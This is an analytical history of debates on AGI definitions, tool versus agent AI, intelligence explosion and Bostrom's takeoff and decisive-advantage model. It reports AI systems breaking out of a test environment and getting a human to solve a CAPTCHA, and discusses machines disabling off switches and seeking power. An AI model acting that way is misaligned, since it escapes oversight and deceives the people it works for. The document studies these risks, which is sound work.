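Yudkowsky also admits that he does not know when the explosion will happen, how smooth it will be, or how capable an AI must be to start it. In 2008 "fast" had meant weeks or hours, but in 2013 he writes that an AI might spend "months or years, or days or seconds" improving itself before it became superintelligent. He thinks an AI far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine could start the explosion. He guesses that it would have to be much better than a program that optimises other programs but could be well short of a very fast artificial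 von Neumann, and he says this guess comes mostly from ignorance.

He also leaves open whether self-improvement would still be fast at human level or would have slowed down by then. This matters, he writes, because it determines whether the world might have time to react "after AGI appears". Here AGI means a machine that people could recognise before the explosion was over, and the explosion is a further event that might come slowly. He is "somewhat uncertain" whether the natural course of events would produce one system or many. He was less curious about this because he intended to build a Friendly AI that would take off locally even if that was a moderately unnatural outcome. The single system was therefore partly a choice, as it had been in the Institute's plans of 2000.

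### Whose predictions were better?

Much of this dispute came from a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that had already made successful predictions, mainly from economics. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was too unlike anything in the past for this approach to work, and complained that everyone chose a different comparison. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and someone online chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

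By 2023, events had tested some of the predictions made in the debate fifteen years earlier. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* looked for these in the debate book, which runs to some 700 pages. Using a single document made it harder to pick out only the embarrassing predictions. The paper judged each one by whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened, and rated five as fairly easy to call.

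| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of scanned human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Will AIs be able to exchange what they have learned? | Only with difficulty | Fairly easily, once designs converge | Hanson |
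| Will improvements in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The author judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Two further questions seemed too vague to judge. One was whether an AI with the right design could do without accumulated human knowledge. Yudkowsky had claimed a success on this point in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models, which are much more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

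The two rows about sharing bear most directly on locality, and readers disputed both. The author pointed out that AI developers had converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. The author added that some networks could even be merged by averaging their internal numbers. A reader replied that merging works only if the networks began their training together, and that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch. Another thought Yudkowsky had meant improvements an AI makes to its own way of thinking, which would be in those internal numbers and not in the published design. Hanson's case is therefore stronger for methods that people can write down than for what a particular network has learned. It also depends on people continuing to publish those methods or failing to keep them secret.

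Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996. In the comments under the post, its author estimated that the computing used in a training run had grown more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms had made training about 44 times as efficient. Yudkowsky was clearly wrong about those years. But other readers argued that algorithms were already becoming the more important source of progress, so this judgment is less certain for later years.

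None of the five questions tests the main claim, because by 2023 no AI had improved itself in the way either man discussed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* appeared on LessWrong, where a later reviewer wrote that if people are still arguing about how a prediction turned out, "it might have been astrology the whole time". The reviewer doubted that the predictions were clear enough to score at all.

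## The Institute's own definitions of AGI and the "tool AI" objection, 2010–2013

While Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how far one AI could pull ahead, Muehlhauser kept hearing a more basic objection, that "AGI" was too ill-defined to discuss. He replied in August 2013 with a MIRI blog post, *What is AGI?*, in which he settled on the economic definition. That definition doesn't require the machine to rewrite itself, be the only one of its kind, or have any power over the world.

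Muehlhauser had defined intelligence in an earlier MIRI post, *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He started from Legg and Hutter's definition and added that if two agents do equally well but one uses far fewer resources, that one is more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this "efficient cross-domain optimization". Muehlhauser treated "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms but had lately used "AGI" almost exclusively, partly because many AI researchers disliked any mention of "human-level" but had no objection to contrasting narrow with general intelligence.

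### Four tests for AGI

To show what generality adds, Muehlhauser imagined a "Kludge AI", which a team makes by bolting together the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Individual people are also bad at most things, he noted, but the Kludge AI might be unable to use in one field what it had learned in another, or to cope with a problem nobody had prepared it for. He then listed four possible tests for AGI, from apparently easiest to hardest:

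1. The Turing test, in the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. A program has to convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation, and must also interpret sound and images.
2. The coffee test, from Goertzel and colleagues. A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine and the coffee.
3. The robot college student test, also from Goertzel. A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets its degree.
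4. Nilsson's employment test. Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence.

Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test. He doubted that any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, but an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train itself in all the skills, by which he meant learning them as an apprentice does, not reprogramming itself. His order of difficulty was a guess. A program without a body might well pass many vocational exams before any robot could find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

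Muehlhauser expected to pick a new definition of AGI within 20 years. In 1976, Good had written that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultraintelligence. Machines beat the best human players about 15 years before Muehlhauser wrote, but AGI still seemed decades away.

The only trace of the strategic actor in these two posts is the definition of intelligence as an agent's power "to optimize the world according to its preferences", which seems to make every intelligent machine an agent. But Muehlhauser meant this very loosely. He quoted with approval a remark that a definition of intelligence should cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer, and a thermostat has preferences only in a weak sense. The employment test does not involve preferences, because an employer who examines a receptionist checks only the work.

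Muehlhauser also wrote that people mostly care whether an AI can replace human workers or improve its own abilities without human help, which he listed as separate levels of performance. The Institute's warnings depended on self-improvement, but his preferred test measures the ability to replace workers.

### The explosion as a separate claim

Other careful statements of the Institute's case also distinguished general ability from what might follow it. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one could do enormous good. A reader could accept the first claim and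 reject the others without misusing the term "human-level AI".

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky call "AGI" the "emerging term of art" for "real" AI and identify generality as what existing programs lack. In their example, a bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but a person can learn to do both by watching them. Their section on AGI leaves out self-redesign, which they introduce three sections later under the heading "Superintelligence".

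Even so, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's section on AGI moves some way towards describing it as an agent. The maker of a toaster can plan for bread, but if someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. An AGI would constantly meet situations its makers had not planned for, so they could not list the right behaviour case by case. They would have to require that its actions do no harm, which a machine can ensure only by predicting the consequences of what it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore describe a general intelligence "with preferences over distant consequences". They derive these preferences from what would make a general machine safe, not from the meaning of "general". Another option is to have the machine make predictions and let people choose what to do, and this soon became one of the main objections to the Institute's case.

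Chalmers (2010), writing from outside the Institute, gave the most exact version of the argument in *The Singularity*, which grew out of a talk at the Institute's Singularity Summit. He distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that, unless something prevents it, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

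The premise that AI will lead to AI+ fills a gap in Good's argument, which started with a machine already far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers based this premise on the idea of an "extendible method" for making intelligent systems, meaning one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

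Machine learning has since proved him right on this point, as developers have repeatedly built more capable systems by training larger networks on more data. But people may do all the extending in this step, so the first AI+ could come from a laboratory's next training run without any machine having improved itself.

Self-improvement, or at least machines designing machines, first appears in Chalmers's argument at the step to AI++, where he relied on the proportionality thesis. If each generation is better than the last by a factor $\delta$, a hundredfold gain takes $\log_\delta 100$ generations, or 49 if each gain is 10% ($\delta = 1.1$). As with Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the speed depends on how long each generation takes. Chalmers expected generations to be short because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than brains.

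Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". If some capacity, such as programming, lets a system build successors with more of that capacity, the capacity will grow. But people care about this growth only if other things grow too, such as the capacity to do science, make weapons or take over the world. He wrote that it is a "substantive question" whether any given capacity is correlated with the one that increases in this way. Even someone who accepts that an explosion would happen therefore needs a separate argument that it would make the system powerful.

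He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might not want to build successors. When he raised at West Point the idea of the government stopping such research, the consensus was that it would not try, because a foreign power might then get there first. He also thought an explosion might be inevitable if the first AI+ greatly valued making greater ones, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might hold it back.

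Chalmers briefly considered an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, and allowed that it might be a useful first step. He thought that relying on such systems would be unstable in the long run, because someone would eventually make AIs with minds like ours, if only by copying brains. He then assumed that AIs have goals, desires and preferences, and conceded that this might be "a sort of anthropomorphism". Later writers have sometimes made the assumption part of the claim itself. Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea, summarises it as a claim about the intelligence of "artificial agents", although he may mean "agents" loosely.

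### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the Institute. In his summary of the Institute's case, an AGI is a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way". It would probably have a utility function, and it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit that function.

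This is very different from a machine that passes vocational exams. Karnofsky presented the summary as his own impression, but he had read a very large part of the Institute's published work and talked at length with its supporters. Muehlhauser reviewed a draft and agreed in general that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been answered clearly in writing by the Institute. So despite the Institute's own definitions, a diligent outsider came away believing that it used "AGI" to mean a superintelligent agent.

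Karnofsky's best-known objection was to the agent. He asked readers to think of Google Maps, which considers many routes, gives each a score for distance and traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, and compared its instructions with those of an agent:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | Find the action that would do most to raise some quantity, given a fixed set of data | The same |
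| Finish | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

A tool differs from an agent only in the last step. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can have the software show the action instead, however clever the calculation is. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software. Even IBM's Watson, which had played a television quiz as an agent, could simply have displayed its best answers with a score for each. He argued that a tool-AGI would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be instructed to bring about a result, and that people could use it to test a proposed utility function before putting it into an agent. He preferred this to trusting a theory of Friendliness in advance, and put the chance of disaster from an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function at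 over 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the design.

Karnofsky complained that the Institute had "simply assumed" that a central utility function would drive an AGI. Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper had a sentence or two on an AI that only answers questions, and the study they cited for its dangers treated it as an agent in a box. Omohundro's paper did not defend the premise Karnofsky questioned, because it made that premise part of its definition of AI.

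Some supporters of the Institute had replied to Karnofsky in conversation that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He argued that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a better tool. He also argued that any software able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be useful as a tool. Other supporters predicted that people would build agents to beat their rivals. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but he thought that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the Institute's theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures.

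### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and argued that it seemed safe because it was described in English. Someone has to write a program that carries out "Show the user the plan", however harmless the phrase sounds.

If Deep Blue advises you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Similarly, an Oracle might give you a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. You would soon ask for explanations that people can understand. The program must then choose among explanations by predicting their effect on you, and it may choose badly. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain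 and near, and the patient gives up and dies sooner, which ends the disease at no cost.

This is a gap in Karnofsky's scheme, because a program that picks its words for their effect on a reader is choosing actions by their expected outcomes, which makes it a goal-directed agent whose only actions are sentences. Karnofsky tried to close the gap in a comment, using Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. A tool version would calculate the best policy and print it by a fixed procedure that has no goal. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy themselves.

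Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts by combining an enormous number of programs, and that its users have no idea what the parts of those programs represent. AIXI can also aim only at patterns in its own sensory data, not at anything in the outside world. A fixed printing procedure therefore avoids manipulation but may print something that nobody can understand. Their disagreement depends on whether people can understand the plans of a machine much more intelligent than they are, and neither man had evidence about that.

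Yudkowsky also doubted that a very capable Oracle could be as simple as Google Maps. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To do better than people at such problems, an Oracle would have to do original computer science and write new programs. But Yudkowsky pointed out that people did this without modifying themselves. He thought it unlikely, "but not impossible", that someone could build a smarter-than-human Oracle that did not improve itself. This was a large concession from the inventor of seed AI, because it allowed for superhuman planning without self-improvement.

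He had a good answer to the claim that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars change their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for approval. Many programs work this way, but people forget them and notice the ones that show suggestions.

In reply to the charge that the Institute had assumed an agent, Yudkowsky listed well-known thinkers, from Good to Isaac Asimov, who had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution. This is a fair defence against a charge of negligence, but it does not show that an AGI has to be an agent. Yudkowsky had come closer in an earlier blog post, which Karnofsky quoted, by arguing that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to find good answers among a vast number of bad ones. But Google Maps does the same with routes, and it has no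 goals for the city itself. Karnofsky's charge was therefore still largely unanswered in 2012, although Yudkowsky had shown that a tool could be dangerous too.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Later defenders of the Institute's view mostly stopped arguing that an AGI must be an agent and argued instead that people would make it one. *Tools want to become agents* (2014), a blog post, considers a person asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could still refuse, but would be rejecting the best plan. Despite the post's title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything.

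In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives two reasons why owners would not refuse. The first is economic. If a person who approves each decision accounts for a share $h$ of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the work by a factor of at most $1/h$. When approval takes half the time, the process can never run more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the person has no such limit. The second reason is that the person may stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

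Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a pure tool. Its suggestions are useful only if people follow them, and when many drivers do, they change the traffic it predicts.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A program that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do anything a tool can by restricting itself to talking. Gwern makes a persuasive case about performance but uses "agent" more broadly than Karnofsky did. Gwern's examples include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network focus on the relevant part of a sentence or picture. Such a network has no aim outside its own calculation, so this kind of agency doesn't make a machine more likely to resist being switched off.

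Karnofsky later gave up part of his position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for not being worried, and thinking that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He changed his mind as he got to know the field and saw how it received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He stopped trusting that experts had an answer, which is different from finding that tool AI is impossible.

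### Tools and agents by 2026

By December 2026, AI companies were selling agents that write and run code, browse the web, send email and spend their users' money. Karnofsky's picture of AGI as a tool by default has failed as a forecast of what people would build, and Gwern's economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also explains that laboratories try to make their AIs act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense.

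The verdict would have been less clear in 2023, when *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* raised the question. GPT-4 could already handle a wide range of subjects but mostly acted only when prompted. Generality came first, and developers deliberately added much of the agency later. That order counts against the idea that a machine with general ability must be an agent.

Karnofsky's two steps also describe current systems fairly well. A language model produces text, and the software around it either shows the text to a person or carries out the commands in it, so developers can use one model both ways. But developers now also train models on tasks that require action, and according to the companion site, training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. The site's examples include an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test,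 and another that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. If training instils such habits, removing the second step does not remove them, and a model that only shows its plans to a person may still try to get around obstacles, including that person.

Both examples show persistence at a task that someone had set. The strategic actor also needs lasting aims, because Omohundro's robot disables its off switch only if it cares about thousands of future games. An agent that books a flight and then stops has no such motive, though it is still an agent in Karnofsky's sense. The commercial success of agents is therefore weak evidence about whether more capable ones would form lasting aims. It is no evidence about whether a superhuman tool would have been safer, since nobody has built one and kept it as a tool.

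Some analysts now explicitly link AGI with agents. RAND, a policy research organisation, has modelled the economy in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AIs work on their own at least as well as people do and can replicate themselves. It associates the possible arrival of AGI with Agent World, where AIs have an ability to self-replicate that Muehlhauser's vocational exams would not test.

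## Bostrom's account of how one system could gain decisive power, 2003–2014

Between 2003 and 2014, Nick Bostrom developed the fullest argument that a single system could come to control the world. Like Chalmers, he argued step by step, but he also covered what goals the machine would have and how it would gain power. He rarely called the machine an "AGI".

### Paperclips and singletons

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human's at almost everything, from science to dealing with people. It might run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue does not qualify because it only plays chess. The scientific community does not qualify either. It can do things that no individual can, but it is too loosely organised to count as one intellect, and nobody can have a conversation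 with it.

The definition requires a single mind but leaves out self-improvement, aims and power. Bostrom added these as separate claims, most of them hedged. He argued that a superintelligence would lead to a more advanced one, because it could build better hardware and improve its own source code. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". A general superintelligence could make its own plans, so it may be better to think of it as an autonomous agent than as a tool. The first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival.

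The paper also contains his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team might build it through a mistake in designing its goal system, and it would then turn first the Earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to show that a machine's goals need not resemble ours. The example is frightening only because it assumes a machine so capable that it already has no rival.

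Bostrom argued, as Omohundro later would, that a machine with a clear top goal would not choose to change it. He drew the hopeful conclusion that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. He recommended building one "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from nanotechnology. Protection from nanotechnology had also been Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying in 1999.

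Two years later, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) turned to the political outcome. He defined a singleton as a world with one top decision-making body, which could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. All of these could solve problems that need worldwide coordination, such as nanotechnology arms races, for which Bostrom cited Gubrud's paper. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

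Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons was that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations, a trend that has nothing to do with AI. Someone could therefore expect a singleton without expecting a machine to take over.

### What a superintelligence would want

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi. He allowed a few exceptions, such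 as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argued that even a highly intelligent machine might not discover what is morally right and act on it, because it could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts. The thesis removes this reason for optimism, but it is only about what is possible. To support the claim that bad goals are likely, he argued that simple goals such as calculating pi are probably easier to build into a machine than human values.

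Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for existential risk needs two notions of intelligence, a general one to reach superintelligence and an instrumental one for the orthogonality thesis. This objection would be serious if general intelligence included the ability to reconsider one's goals. But the danger comes from the ability to design computers or weapons, which seems to require only skill at finding means to ends.

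According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom listed five: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. The list resembles Omohundro's, but Bostrom disliked the word "drive", noting that people have good reasons to file their tax returns without having a drive to do it.

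This thesis lets us predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. It also seems to apply to modest goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It could still use more resources to check its count, and then to check again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

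Bostrom qualified most items on the list. An agent may have little need for more intelligence if it has reliable expert advice, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself permanently to a rock. An agent with poor technology may find that expansion uses more resources than it gains, and one with powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. Intelligence is very valuable in the special case of an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Unlimited expansion likewise makes most sense for a machine that nobody can oppose. The two theses therefore describe how a machine might use a dominant position, but Bostrom still needed to explain how it would gain one.

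### The names in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2014) gave that account in *Superintelligence* and warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong. The account begins with machines that match people in general intelligence, meaning they have common sense and can learn, reason and plan across a wide range of subjects. This is close to the modest definition of AGI, but Bostrom calls it "human-level machine intelligence" and reports surveys in which experts estimated when it would arrive. He uses Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" for the machine that improves itself, and "superintelligence" for what it may become.

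Bostrom made his arguments of 2003, 2005 and 2012 without using the name "AGI", although he and Yudkowsky had called it an emerging term of art in their handbook chapter. In the book's chapter on strategic advantage, he uses "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a research field. He is discussing how governments might watch for an intelligence explosion, and points out that people with a long-standing interest in such research leave traces, such as papers and conference talks. Bostrom used three terms where a summary of the book as a prediction that AGI will take over the world uses only one, and most of his argument is about how to get from each of the three to the next.

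Bostrom also considers alternatives to a single dominant machine. One chapter distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from better thinking, and from many minds working together. Another, on "multipolar" outcomes in which no one power is in charge, covers wages, population growth and whether the powers might later unite by treaty. He treats it as an open question whether there will be one superintelligent power or many, and his answer depends mainly on how fast the takeoff is.

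### Effort and resistance

His model of the takeoff is one equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom wrote that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

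Recalcitrance often rises as people use up the easiest improvements, but it can fall again. In a jigsaw puzzle the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces are easy. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low for an AI near human level:

- Programmers might lack one key insight, so that the AI jumps well past human level when they find it.
- A program that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed might master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.
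- If the AI runs on a single PC, its owners could buy thousands of times as much computing power for a million dollars.

He called unused resources of this kind an "overhang". In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why any overhang would be left, since a machine that could read so quickly would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models later did roughly that, learning from a large part of the internet while they were still much worse than people at most tasks. Bostrom conceded that the first human-level AI might need supercomputers that would be expensive to duplicate.

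He expected optimization power to rise in two phases. At first people do most of the work, and they try harder as the project shows promise. Later the AI does most of it. He wrote the total as

$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

where the last term counts only the outside work that helps this particular system. At the "crossover", the system's own contribution overtakes the other two combined. From then on, any gain in intelligence also adds substantially to the effort available for the next gain.

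*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far away the crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. The company's next improvement would then arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be strong only if Google supplied nearly everything its staff needed for their work.

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate one more likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

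### Solving the equation

To see what the feedback does, suppose that the AI does all the work and that its optimization power equals its intelligence, $I$. If recalcitrance is a constant $k$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad I = I_0\, e^{t/k}$$

where $I_0$ is its intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth, which need not be fast. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings. That is ten weeks if each doubling takes a week, but 15 years if each takes 18 months.

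Now suppose that improvement gets easier as the AI becomes more intelligent, so that recalcitrance is $1/I$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2, \qquad I = \frac{I_0}{1 - I_0 t}$$

At $t = 1/I_0$ the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. In reality, physical limits would stop the growth first.

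The book's worked example includes people as well. Their effort is a constant $c$, and recalcitrance is again $1/I$. Before the crossover only their effort counts, so $dI/dt = cI$ and intelligence doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the AI's effort equals theirs, and after that

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\, I$$

Solving this for the time at which the AI has grown to $n$ times its crossover level gives

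$$t = 18 \log_2 \frac{2n}{n+1} \ \text{months}$$

Bostrom correctly gives 7.5 months for the first doubling and 18 months after the crossover for the blow-up. He also writes that the AI grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, a harmless error, since the formula gives 17.97 months. The curve is so steep by then that at 17.9 months, about two days earlier, the AI has grown only about 260-fold.

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman works out what happens with other kinds of recalcitrance. The table compares four cases in which the AI does all the work, starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first gains 1 unit a year.

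| Recalcitrance | Type of growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | Infinite in finite time | Just under 1 year |
| Constant | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| Rises as $\sqrt{I}$ | Quadratic | 61 years |
| Rises as $I$ | Linear | 999 years |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a version of the last case against Bostrom and complains that he never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom mentions it several times, and had already argued that a fast takeoff is still possible when recalcitrance is constant or moderately increasing, as long as optimization power grows quickly enough. But the third row of the table shows that even a moderate increase can slow takeoff considerably, unless people add a lot of their own effort or growth starts out very fast.

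Benthall also argues that a machine cannot get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. Once it calculates without error and as fast as its hardware allows, it needs better hardware or more data, which it must get from the outside world. This limit is real, but a machine still far from perfect calculation could improve a lot before reaching it.

### Does improvement get easier or harder?

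Bostrom argued for a recalcitrance of $1/I$ by supposing that faster chips and better software had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. As Hoffman points out, Bostrom acknowledged in a note that the effort going into chips had grown. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the research effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

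Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance was rising is true of percentage gains, but Bostrom's equation uses absolute gains. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Eighteen times the effort therefore produced about three million times the gain. Recalcitrance per transistor fell almost as steeply as $1/I$, and with these figures the equation still leads to infinite growth in finite time.

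His stronger objection is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If we measure intelligence by such results, eighteen times the effort produced about the same gain as before, so recalcitrance rose eighteenfold and growth would be slower than exponential. Whether the equation predicts an explosion depends on the unit of intelligence, and Bostrom never chose one. Setting effort equal to intelligence requires a unit in which doubling intelligence doubles the research done, and neither transistor counts nor chess ratings obviously meet that condition.

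Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Artificial researchers might work faster, but they would still face the harder ideas that remain. Bottlenecks are another problem, because a step that nobody can speed up limits the whole process, as in Gwern's example of a person who has to approve every decision. For a self-improving AI, that step might be building chip factories or generating electricity.

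Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for an AI that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. They are a strong objection to growth by a factor of a thousand or a million. But a project only needs a large enough lead to dominate its rivals, and nobody knows how large that is. If a tenfold lead were enough, Bostrom's conclusion could hold despite most of these objections. Slow growth would still weaken the conclusion because, as Thorstad notes, it gives other projects time to compete and everyone else time to react.

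### Why a short takeoff favours one project

To judge whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the likely gap between the leader and the runner-up. For the gap he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed:

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
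| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

All six gaps are longer than a takeoff lasting days and shorter than one lasting decades. The first project would therefore almost certainly finish a fast takeoff before the second began, while several projects would go through a slow takeoff together.

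A moderate takeoff might or might not give one project a decisive lead. Suppose each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead of its rival. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

Even a one-month gap could be enough if growth followed the book's worked example. By the time the leader had grown a thousandfold from its crossover level, the follower would have grown only about 25-fold, so the leader would be 40 times ahead. If intelligence had kept doubling every 18 months, a one-month lead would never put the leader more than 4% ahead.

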